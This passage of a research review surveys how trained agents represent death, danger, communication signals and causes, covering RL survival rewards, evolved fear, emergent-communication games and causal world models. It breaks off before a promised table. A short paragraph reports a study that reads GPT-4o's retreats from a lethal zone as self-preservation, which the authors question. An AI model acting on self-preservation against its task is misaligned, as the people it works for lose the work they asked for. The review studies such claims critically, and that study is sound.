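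Subtracting 1 from every reward can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although the same change would make no difference in a world that never ends. Yoshida's rewards are never positive, so their sum has to cover a fixed number of steps. If the sum stopped at death, the agent could avoid later penalties by dying early.

### Why death cannot teach the agent that dies

Q-learning corrects its value estimates using the next state, and there is no next state after death. If death carries no penalty and the agent has not yet found any reward, its predicted and actual rewards are both zero, so there is no error to learn from. Once it has learned to expect reward, death produces an error because that reward doesn't arrive. But the network can learn from this error only because the programmer restarts the world and keeps the weights, and a dead animal or a robot that has destroyed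 itself can't be restarted.

A survivor's experience is also misleading. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it should put the probability of the safe world at 1/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 89%, even if it is in the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove a general version for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. Its estimated probability of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still expect death from actions it hasn't taken.

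*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes pauses from permanent shutdown. An agent that its operators have often paused and restarted could infer the pauses from gaps in its history, but no agent's history can contain its own permanent shutdown.

Agents in simulations can be restarted after a disaster, but they can still forget what they learned about it. According to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), deep reinforcement learning agents periodically return to catastrophic states because they forget them as their policies change. The proposed remedy is a separate "fear" model that learns to predict the probability of imminent catastrophe and penalises the agent accordingly. This improved results on several Atari games. The fear model represents danger, but it has its own training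 objective, so its success doesn't show that reward alone would produce such a representation.

Another remedy is for the agent to learn from someone else. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave a network short image sequences standing in for a parent's warnings, each with a value attached. The agent then received an internal penalty when its recent observations resembled the sequences in memory. It learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated environment without first dying in them.

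Animals also inherit some of their caution. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with reinforcement learning agents in an arena where a robot predator punished them with air blasts, which were simulated for the agents. The mice avoided the robot after one blast, while the agents typically needed several. Both reached the goal at similar rates (86% for the mice and about 80% for the agents), but the mice visited 77% of the arena and the agents 21.3%.

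Han and colleagues describe the agents as lacking a self-preservation instinct. But the agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a blast, so a risky shortcut may have been a good choice under that reward. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 200 during training, the agents took more varied paths and followed walls more, as the mice did.

### Evolving a fear of predators

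Selection doesn't require the dead individual to learn. When a predator eats its prey, the prey's inherited traits become rarer, and the survivors' offspring may inherit something that helps them learn to stay away. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated this process with up to 450 prey and 50 predators in a two-dimensional world. Each animal inherited four weights that defined its reward:

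r = w_eat × food eaten + 0.01 w_act × effort + 0.1 w_prey × closeness of prey + 0.1 w_pred × closeness of predator

Closeness measures how near the nearest visible animal of that kind is, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (contact). If w_pred is −20, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces the prey's reward by 1 unit at every step, before any attack, so the prey can learn from the penalty while it is still alive.

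Every newborn started with a random network and learned its behaviour with PPO during its life. It inherited only the reward weights, with small random changes. Animals died if they ran out of energy, and they were more likely to die when they were old or had little energy. Those with more energy were more likely to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation for 10.24 million steps with each of five random seeds, which produced between 473 and 501 generations of prey.

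In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strongly positive weight for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that gathering in groups may have made it less necessary for individual prey to avoid predators.

One run contained both strategies. After about 5 million steps, its prey split into two lineages. In one, the weight for predators was mostly positive and the prey formed larger groups. In the other, the weight was mostly negative, and the prey were more solitary and turned away from nearby predators more sharply. The second lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps.

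When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators wider mouths, which could catch prey from more angles, the prey's fear increased: their weight for predators became more negative, while their weight for other prey rose. More food weakened this fear, and in the richest environment most prey had a positive weight for predators. That result is less certain because frequent extinctions left only 5 of the 13 runs there for analysis.

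In another experiment, stationary pitfalls replaced the predators. The weight for seeing a pitfall became positive in all five runs that avoided extinction. Food tended to accumulate around the pitfalls. A collision removed 10 units of energy, which a well-fed agent could survive, and some agents survived three or four. The pitfalls differed from the predators in movement, deadliness and the amount of food nearby, so the experiment can't show which difference prevented fear from evolving.

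"Fear" here means an inherited reward weight that multiplies a sensor reading. The sensors already distinguish predators from prey and food, so the agents don't have to learn what a predator looks like. Kanagawa and Doya did not probe the networks, and the reward weights alone don't show what the networks represent. A prey with a weight of +20 has as much reason to track predators as one with a weight of −20, since a predator's position affects the reward equally in both cases. We can infer from the sign whether selection favoured approach or avoidance, but not how well the prey represented the danger.

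### Measuring information by its effect on survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to identify the information that a system needs to keep existing. They begin with all the information that the system has about its environment, meaning every statistical correlation between the two. They then scramble the correlation, let events unfold for a time τ, and compare the system's viability V with what it would otherwise have been:

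value of information = V(unscrambled, at time τ) − V(scrambled, at time τ)

A rock's correlations with its surroundings have almost no value for its survival, because moving rocks to different fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year. The same is true of a hurricane that is moved from one stretch of warm ocean to another. But a bird that has hidden food is more likely to die if it is moved to a random forest, because it can't find the food. Correlations can also have negative value, as when a mutant bacterium detects food and swims away from it.

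The semantic information is the amount left after scrambling as much of the information as possible without reducing the system's viability. Suppose a bird has hidden its food in one of four trees, all equally likely, and remembers which tree (2 bits) and whether it is raining (1 bit). It has time to search one tree, and its chance of surviving the winter is 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.1 if it doesn't.

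If we measure viability by the chance of survival, scrambling the memory of the tree lowers it from 0.90 to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Scrambling the memory of the rain does not change it. The bird therefore has 2 bits of semantic information out of 3. If it had time to search two trees, it would need to remember only which pair contained the food, and the semantic information would fall to 1 bit.

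A probe could find information about the rain in this bird's memory. An intervention might also show that the bird uses this information, for example to sing differently when it rains. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the information would still be meaningless unless the song affected the bird's survival.

The answer depends on where researchers draw the boundary between system and environment, on the starting conditions and on the time allowed. Over one hour, the memory of the tree may be worth nothing. The answer also depends on the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so a system counts as more viable when there is less uncertainty about its physical state. A system with high entropy has probably left the narrow range of states in which it can live, but a system with low entropy may still be dead, as a frozen bird is. Their framework allows other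 measures, such as the survival probability in the example.

### How representation grows over generations

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami measured how information inside agents changed as they evolved. Selection favoured agents that caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones, but the agents did not have to stay alive. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle. From a single observation, the agent often could not tell a block's size and could never tell its direction, so it had to combine observations over time.

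The researchers needed a measure that would exclude information the agent could simply read from its sensors. A camera's memory matches the scene, but only because it copies the input. They defined representation as

R = I(E : M | S),

the information that internal states M share with the environment E once the sensor states S are known. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the sensors show which side it is on, an internal copy adds nothing and R = 0. If the sensors show nothing but the network remembers the side, R = 1 bit. Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four bits: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction.

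Two kinds of network, each with 16 nodes, evolved for 10,000 generations in 200 separate runs. One was an artificial neural network, and the other was a "Markov brain", a network of logic gates whose wiring and functions evolve. Average fitness and average R rose in both. Markov brains reached higher values, and 18 of the 200 runs produced a perfect player. The best neural network made the right decision for 77 of 80 blocks.

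As the Markov brains evolved, the sensors' latest readings predicted the agent's next move less well, which suggests that internal states increasingly guided behaviour. Both kinds of network held more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present one. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that the capacity to represent evolves, while each agent forms its representations as it watches a block fall.

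At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to be fitter (a correlation of 0.55), but neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10). The researchers suggest that neural networks have more difficulty forming memories. The measurement may also have contributed, because the researchers calculated R after reducing each hidden unit's continuous activity to positive or negative, which can only remove information about the environment. The neural networks may therefore have represented more than their R indicates.

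### Foraging among predators

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents with several bodily needs in ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid of which the agent sees only a 9×11 window. The agent must find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators that appear near the food. Its reward depends on four internal variables:

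r = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

When all four variables are above 5, the agent earns 0.5 per step. According to the paper, the reward is positive only in that case, but the formula also gives 0.3 when one variable is below 5 and 0.1 when two are. A food level of 9 earns no more than a level of 6, but a good value estimate should still distinguish them because an agent at 6 will drop below 5 sooner.

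The main agents used PPO and a recurrent network with 512 units. In new arenas, they first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to food patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of patch 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and where they had eaten less often. They avoided patches where they had met more predators. Agents without a recurrent network performed much worse, which is further evidence that the task requires memory.

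The researchers then used linear decoders to read the agent's position relative to its starting point from its recurrent activity. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future, and a single decoder worked across different arenas. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memory and planning.

However, these networks were also trained to predict their own position. Without this second objective, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The survival reward alone therefore did not produce a position signal that a linear decoder could find, even though position was useful. The evidence for planning is also weaker than in Sokoban, where editing the decoded plan changed the agent's route. An agent's future position may be predictable from its habits or current course, even if it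 has no plan.

### The missing probes for threat and need

Very little direct evidence shows how networks trained to survive represent danger or bodily need. ForageWorld comes closest. It recorded agents' internal activity alongside hunger, thirst and encounters with predators, but its decoders targeted position. The agents avoided dangerous patches, which suggests that they remembered where they had met predators. This doesn't show whether their networks represented danger itself or simply assigned those places a low value.

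Hunger is a poor target for a simple probe because ForageWorld agents receive their food level as an input, and even an untrained network would probably pass some of that information on. A better target would be something the agent has to infer, such as how long it can go without food given the distance to the nearest patch. To study threat, researchers could probe for a predator that has moved out of sight and compare the result with that from an untrained network. They could then edit the agent's network activity to indicate a nearby predator and check whether the agent abandons its food. Because the agent might do so only because the edit lowered its estimated value in general, they would also need to test whether it flees from the predator's supposed position.

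Cautious behaviour can't replace such tests, because it can arise without any survival objective. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) told language models to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o often retreated and succeeded in 33.3% of trials, while several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded every time. The paper interprets the retreats as self-preservation, although nobody had programmed the models to survive. But a model may have learned from text that people avoid poison, or reasoned that a dead agent can't bring back treasure.

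### Is survival reward under another name?

An agent that must survive needs to make the same distinctions as an agent that maximises a particular reward. An agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive, without discounting, maximises its expected lifespan. In the sixteen-state world, an agent that earns 1 for surviving the current step needs to know whether a predator is present, and so does an agent selected for surviving that step. The equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved also means that an agent can act sensibly about death without representing it explicitly, because assigning a value of zero to everything after death is enough.

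Natural selection, however, favours leaving more descendants over living longer. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's study needed roughly 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, so those that gathered food beside a pitfall could leave more descendants than those that stayed safe. An agent rewarded only for staying alive would have less reason to take that risk, and once it had eaten enough, it might not need to track the food near pitfalls at all. The two objectives can therefore require different representations, even though both may be called "survival".

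Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that when a scientist assigns a system its goal, information that serves the goal has meaning for the scientist, while information that keeps the system in existence has meaning for the system itself. If a robot counts cars, scrambling its information about the cars ruins its score but doesn't threaten its existence, so by their definition the information isn't semantic. If the owner scraps robots that count badly, the same information becomes semantic over any period long enough to include the owner's decision. This is a real difference in the consequences of an error, but it need not change anything inside the robot.

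An experiment could test whether the source of the training signal affects what agents represent. Researchers could place identical networks in the same world, train some with a reward for each step alive and others with a homeostatic reward, and evolve the rest by selection. They would then compare the internal states of agents that behave alike. DQN and PPO agents that solved the same maze organised their representations differently, so agents that survive equally well might also represent food or danger differently.

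## What do agents represent when they must communicate?

A speaker only has to encode what its listener needs and doesn't already know, which may be much less than the speaker sees. Researchers in the field of emergent communication study this by letting networks invent their own signals.

### The referential game

The standard experiment is the referential game, which derives from the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe the usual form:

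1. The speaker observes a target, such as a picture of a dog.
2. It sends a message of one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The listener receives the message and a set of candidates, made up of the target and one or more distractors.
4. The listener picks a candidate, and both agents earn a reward if it is the target.

The symbols mean nothing at first. If the speaker happens to send symbol 7 for the dog and the listener happens to pick the dog, training makes both choices more likely. Over many rounds, the agents come to use the symbols consistently.

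The game has many variants. The speaker may or may not see the distractors, and the two agents may see the same picture of the target or different ones. In the generative version, the listener has to produce something, such as a reconstruction of the target. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists this version among the main types.

### How distractors decide what to encode

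Suppose a world contains only a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The speaker has two symbols and sees the target but not the single distractor. The table gives the listener's chance of success if it guesses whenever the message fits both candidates.

| What the two symbols separate | Distractor differs only in colour | Distractor differs only in shape | Distractor is any other object |
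|---|---|---|---|
| Red from blue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Circles from squares | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Red circle and blue square from the other two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If distractors differ from the target only in colour, shape isn't worth encoding, and vice versa. With random distractors, all three codes do equally well, although the third has no word for any colour or shape. The third code is the best choice if the distractor sometimes differs only in colour and sometimes only in shape.

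A speaker that sees both candidates has still more freedom. The agents can rank the four objects in any order and use one symbol for the higher-ranked candidate and the other for the lower-ranked one. All 24 rankings give perfect success.

Distractors that resemble the target generally require finer messages. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) grades referential games into four levels on this basis, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that uniformly drawn distractors lead to coarse messages.

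### Agreement without concepts

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated two games by Lazaridou and colleagues to examine what agents represent when they communicate about photographs. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object. A network already trained to recognise objects converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and each agent learned its own representation of that list. The speaker saw the target and one distractor, which was always a different kind of object, and sent one of 100 symbols. In the first game the listener saw the same two photographs, and in the second it saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object.

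The researchers expected both agents to preserve the similarities in the input, where pictures of the same kind of object tend to lie close together. They used similarity analysis to test this. In the first game, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. The speaker's and listener's representations correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents' representations were less similar to each other (0.39) and more similar to the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

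Pictures of the same kind had moved apart, which contradicts the explanation that the agents had merged them because they never had to tell one dog from another. Two avocados with a similarity of 0.82 in the input had a similarity of −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. The second game reduced these distortions without removing them, and only 19 of its 100 runs succeeded.

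Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The table gives the success rates of the best run from each game. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The ranking strategy from the four-object world would explain this result. If both agents compute the same score for any input, "the higher one" identifies the target whether the inputs are photographs or noise. Agreeing on the score requires the agents' representations to align, but the score doesn't have to correspond to any kind of object. A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers switched which input in a pair of noise inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, so the symbol depended on how the two inputs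 compared.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the representations don't capture the conceptual properties of the objects. The noise test shows that the signals can work without concepts, but not that the representations contain no information about concepts. Agents that succeed 83% of the time with different pictures must be using something that pictures of the same kind share, even if only a typical colour or texture. A probe for the kind of object would have measured how much of this information the representations contained.

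*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) found the same drift with DINOv2, a newer image network. The speaker saw only the target, so it could not compare the candidates, yet the agents still did better than chance when communicating about noise. An absolute code, such as one symbol for high scores and another for low ones, could explain this.

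They then added a penalty that grew whenever the two agents' representations diverged from each other or from the input. The penalty stopped the drift, but the agents did no better on difficult pairs, such as a tree fallen on a car and a car crashed into a tree. The agents could also still communicate about noise. Keeping conceptual information in the representation therefore isn't enough to make agents use it if simpler codes earn the same reward.

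### Communicating about sets

Some of the simpler codes fail when the speaker must name several targets at once. Suppose the speaker in the four-object world must sometimes pick out the red objects and sometimes the circles. Under any fixed ranking, "the higher two" always refers to the same pair, so a ranking can pick out only one of these pairs. The speaker has to represent both colour and shape.

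Mu and Goodman (2021) compared three games in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*. In the first, all the targets were copies of a single object. In the second, both agents saw the same set of different examples of a concept, such as several red triangles. In the third, each agent saw its own examples of the concept. The last two games can also test concepts that the first cannot. A message about a single blue circle could mean "blue" or "blue circle", but a message about blue objects of several shapes has to leave out the shape.

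With coloured shapes, the measured agreement between messages and concepts was 0.04 for single objects, 0.59 for shared sets and 0.66 for separate examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With photographs of birds, it rose less, from 0.05 to 0.17 and 0.26. But accuracy on new shape concepts fell in the harder games, from 98% for single objects to 87% for shared sets and 75% for separate examples.

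Agents trained on single objects communicated very successfully, but their codes did not transfer. They scored 56% on sets, and only 50%, which is chance, when each agent saw separate examples, even though the concepts were ordinary combinations such as "red triangle". By contrast, agents trained with separate examples scored 83% on single objects.

Mu and Goodman trained the image encoders together with the rest of each agent but analysed only the messages. A systematic message could come from an encoder that separates colour from shape, or from later layers that extract the two from a representation that mixes them.

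### Communicating about tools and places

In a referential game, the listener only has to identify the target, but listeners outside the laboratory usually want information for some further task. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, gave one agent a fruit and the other agent two tools, each described by a list of properties. The agents exchanged single symbols until one chose a tool, and both earned a reward if it was the better one for the fruit.

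Agents that could not communicate chose the right tool 88.5% of the time, because some tools are useful for most fruits. Agents that could communicate did so 97.4% of the time, and 95.3% of the time for kinds of fruit that were not in training. To check that the messages mattered, the researchers replaced them with others and measured how much the partner's next action or reply changed. In 78% of games, each agent substantially influenced the other at least once.

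A classifier that read the whole conversation identified the fruit in 37% of games, compared with 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. It identified the two tools in 31% and 24% of games, compared with 9% and 8%. These modest figures are compatible with near-perfect play, because if a peach and a nectarine call for the same tool, one symbol can stand for both without hurting the listener's performance. A classifier for properties that affect the choice of tool, such as hardness, would have tested this explanation directly.

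The two agents also used different codes. Each had learned to understand its partner's signals rather than its own, so when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, well below the score without communication.

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) studied messages about places. A navigator moved through realistic buildings to find coloured cylinders in a given order. It saw through a camera and knew the colour of its next goal. A second agent, the oracle, had a map showing the goals and the navigator's position, but didn't know which goal came next.

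In episodes with three goals, navigators without an oracle found 26% of the goals. Navigators with an oracle found 63% when messages were two unrestricted numbers and 70% when messages were weights on two learned "words". A single agent that had the map also found 70%. With unrestricted messages, a linear probe correctly identified the colour the navigator was looking for, out of eight, in 70% of cases. The oracle's reply indicated where that goal lay relative to the navigator, and a probe chose the correct one of four angle ranges 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the version with words, the replies fell into three groups, which roughly meant "behind you", "close in front" and "further ahead".

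The navigator needs a direction relative to itself in order to turn, which explains why the messages contain one. But the design also made this format easy to learn, because a program centred the map on the navigator and rotated it to match the navigator's heading before the oracle's network received it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that communication would teach an oracle to convert an ordinary map into such directions.

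The navigator evidently relied on its camera instead of the oracle's replies once it could see something that looked like the goal. Random replies did not affect its performance if they came only when the goal was in view. When the researchers placed a false goal in the building and left the oracle's map unchanged, the share of goals found dropped to 29%.

### Complexity and informativeness

The task influences which features a message describes, but a speaker also has to settle how finely to describe them. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat this as a trade-off. Let M be the meaning the speaker has in mind, W the word it sends and Y the thing it is thinking of. An efficient vocabulary minimises

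I(M; W) − β I(W; Y).

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or how much information the words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second is its informativeness, or how much the words reveal about the thing itself. β sets how much added complexity an extra bit of informativeness offsets.

The two terms differ because perception is imprecise. Suppose four shades are equally common: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. A speaker who sees one of them is 75% sure of the shade and thinks it could be the other shade of the same colour. Lower scores are better.

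| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score if β = 2 | Score if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.89 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −9.89 |

"Red" and "blue" are far more informative than "light" and "dark" for the same complexity, because the speaker rarely confuses red with blue. Naming each shade adds one more bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of information, so it is the best of these four vocabularies only when β exceeds about 5.3.

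Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the names that speakers of 110 languages and American English gave to 330 colour chips. They modelled each meaning as a bell curve around a chip in a space based on human colour perception. Every language was nearly as informative as possible for its complexity. Adjusting β alone also produced artificial vocabularies that resembled those of individual languages. The researchers had to use the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, but the fit held for languages they had left out of that estimate. For those languages, the average deviation from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a model that measured complexity by counting common colour words.

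*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the analysis and found that the languages cluster towards the simpler end of the range. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) extended the same formula to words for relatives.

Neural networks can reach similar solutions without this formula as their objective. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to tell colours apart in a communication game. The resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but this depended on the networks using discrete symbols. The form of the channel therefore helped determine which distinctions the agents kept, as did the reward.

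An informative vocabulary may still be poor for a particular task. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The best words for keeping the car straight are "straight" and "veering", but they carry only 0.18 bits on average if all angles are equally likely and "straight" covers 10 of the 360 degrees. Words that divide the circle into halves carry a full bit and could later help with turning left or right, but the driver may not be able to tell from them whether the car is going straight.

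Tucker and colleagues trained agents on a weighted combination of task reward, informativeness and low complexity. Across games with colours, photographs and navigation, pressure for informativeness helped agents learn faster and perform better on new kinds of input. Limiting complexity brought the agents' vocabularies closer to human ones.

### Does communication change the encoder?

A speaker can learn a new vocabulary without changing how it processes images. *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the image encoder changes too. The images showed 64 kinds of object, defined by four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The speaker and listener usually saw different pictures of the target, with different walls, floors and viewing angles, so those details could not help them.

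Each encoder first learned to classify the objects. By default it grouped them mainly by colour, with similarities that correlated at 0.63 with colour, 0.10 with size and 0.06 with shape. The researchers gave encoders other preferences by changing the classification labels. To create a preference for shape, for example, they treated other objects of the same shape as partly correct answers.

They then trained a default listener to understand a speaker whose encoder grouped objects by shape. The listener's own encoder became more sensitive to shape and less to colour, and its representations moved closer to the speaker's. The speaker's weights were fixed and the listener received only the speaker's messages, so the preference had passed through the language. The same thing happened when the two agents developed a language together.

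Communication also improved the encoder's overall match to the three attributes. The correlation rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 when the listener learned an existing language, and to 0.54 when both agents were learning. Communication made the encoder emphasise what the messages mentioned, while continued training on classification preserved the rest. Without classification training, the default agent still acquired its partner's preference, but the overall match didn't improve.

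The agents had little to gain from describing every attribute of an object. With only two distractors, a speaker that named just the colour would succeed about 78% of the time, and one that named any two attributes would succeed about 95% of the time. Agents with matching encoders scored between 91% and 97%, although they had enough possible messages to use a different one for every kind of object.

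In control games, Ohmer and colleagues made one attribute irrelevant and kept the agents' encoders fixed. Agents whose encoders emphasised the two relevant attributes earned the most with partners like themselves. A population of them would be stable, because a newcomer with a different encoder would earn less. This suggests that selection would favour such encoders, but Ohmer and colleagues did not simulate their evolution.

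Two experiments from 2026 use much richer images but keep the encoders frozen, so they can't show whether communication would reshape them. In *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), a listener picks the target from 128 photographs, and both agents use the same frozen DINOv2 network. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, gave the two agents different frozen networks and no shared reward. One agent proposes a caption made of initially meaningless symbols. The other compares it with a caption of its own and accepts it with probability

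min(1, fit of the proposed caption / fit of its own caption),

where "fit" is how probable the caption makes the listener's own view of the image. The listener then learns from whichever caption it kept.

The agents learned to write captions that gave each other useful visual information, but the captions conveyed less when the agents' encoders differed more. With two sizes of DINOv2, the agents shared fewer captions, though each remained as specific as before. When one agent used DINOv2 and the other used MAE, a network trained to reconstruct masked images, the shared captions became fewer and coarser, and they matched one agent's representation better than the other's. The encoders stayed fixed during the game, so the distinctions the agents could share depended on what their encoders already represented.

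## When does training lead an agent to represent causes?

An animal that hears a bird's alarm call can benefit from knowing that calls and predators tend to occur together. To decide whether silencing the bird would make it safer, it also needs to know whether the calls attract predators. Suppose that calls and predators each occur half of the time, and that 80% of the time either both are present or both are absent. After a call, the chance of a predator is then 0.8. At least three worlds would produce exactly these figures:

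- Predators cause calls. Birds call with probability 0.8 when a predator is near and 0.2 otherwise.
- Calls attract predators. A predator comes with probability 0.8 after a call and 0.2 after silence.
- Dusk brings out both. It is dusk half of the time, and calls and predators each independently match it (present at dusk, absent otherwise) about 89% of the time.

Researchers define causation by the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves every other mechanism in the world unchanged. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) means setting X to x. X is a cause of Y if, for some values x and x′,

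P(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′)).

Suppose a researcher plays a recorded call. If predators cause calls, the observed probability of a predator and a call together is P(predator) × P(call | predator). The recording replaces only the second factor, so the chance of a predator stays at 0.5. If calls attract predators instead, the recording raises that chance to 0.8.

| World | Chance of a predator after hearing a call | Chance of a predator after playing a call | Chance of a call after removing any predator |
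|---|---|---|---|
| Predators cause calls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Calls attract predators | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dusk brings out both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network trained only on observations can learn the 0.8 but not the results of the two interventions. Thomas (2025) explains in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* why no amount of data or capacity changes this. A function that computed the effect of an intervention from the observed distribution alone would have to give different answers for the same input. Thomas uses this argument against the idea that networks, as they grow, converge on a single representation of reality sufficient for every task. The argument also goes further than Liu's predictive-causal gap, because the problem would remain even if an encoder discarded nothing.

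Extra assumptions can sometimes settle the question. For example, if predators always arrive before the calls begin, the calls can't have attracted them. But dusk could still cause both, by bringing out the predators first and setting off the birds later.

### What acting adds

An agent that plays recorded calls can carry out the intervention itself. But if it plays them only at dusk, predators will tend to appear when it does so, even if the calls have no effect. Playing them at random times removes this correlation. Acting gives direct evidence only about variables that the agent can change, which do not include the time of day.

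An agent that sees only images has the further problem of finding the variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions can do this. They assume a world with d hidden variables, such as the position of a cup and the angle of a door. Each variable depends on variables from the previous step, the latest action and its own independent noise. The training loss is

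L = −E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ)

where z is the representation and a is the action. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

Each component of the representation provably tracks exactly one hidden variable, though the order and scale may differ, if the following conditions hold. Different states must produce different images, and at least 2d + 1 actions must affect the variables in sufficiently different ways, where d is the number of hidden variables. A world with five variables therefore needs at least 11 such actions. Training must also find the best possible solution, with λ greater than 1.

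A drifting ball illustrates why the actions have to differ. Suppose the ball drifts at random, equally strongly along the east–west and north–south directions. A network could describe its position along these two directions or along the two diagonals and predict equally well. Now suppose an action switches on a wind that doubles the typical east–west drift. Under that action, the random movements along the two diagonals have a correlation of magnitude 0.6. Their predictor treats the noise in each component as independent, so it fits the diagonals less well, and training favours the original directions.

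### When the information is there but mixed

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues matched each component of the representation with a hidden variable and used the average strength of the rank correlations as a score. A score of 1 means every component rises or falls steadily with its own variable. In synthetic worlds, increasing the number of action settings from five to fifty raised the score from 0.86 to 0.96. Hiding parts of the observation, so that different states could look alike, lowered it from 0.96 to 0.53.

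A-JEPA also scored higher than two other JEPAs in four visual control environments. In one of these, a nonlinear decoder could recover the state almost perfectly from a competing method's representation (R² = 0.989), but the matching score was only 0.485 because the components mixed several variables. A good decoder can undo such mixing, but a mixed representation is harder to use for interventions, since editing one component to move a cup may also move a door.

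Recovering the variables doesn't automatically reveal which ones affect which. In the synthetic worlds, even with matching scores of about 0.96, the best score for recovering the causal links was about 0.70, where 1 means every link is correct and none is missing. The theory also assumes that causes take one step to act, so it doesn't cover variables that affect each other within the same step.

In a final test, A-JEPA learned from videos of three kinds of robot and then predicted the movements of two others. After 20 steps, its predictions still had an R² above 0.90, while the other methods' predictions had deteriorated much more. But this R² measures how well the predictions match the network's own encodings of later images, so the test doesn't show that A-JEPA had found the new robots' true causal variables.

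### Hiding whole objects

A predictor can often guess where a ball will go next from its recent path, without considering other objects. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut during part of training. A frozen encoder first divides each video frame into "slots", each meant to represent one object. Training then hides some objects' slots in every observed frame except the first, which identifies the object. The network has to fill in the missing history and predict the future. If a visible ball suddenly changes direction, for instance, the network can infer that a hidden ball may have hit it.

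The test used CLEVRER, a collection of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. The table gives the percentage of these questions answered correctly with each of two object encoders.

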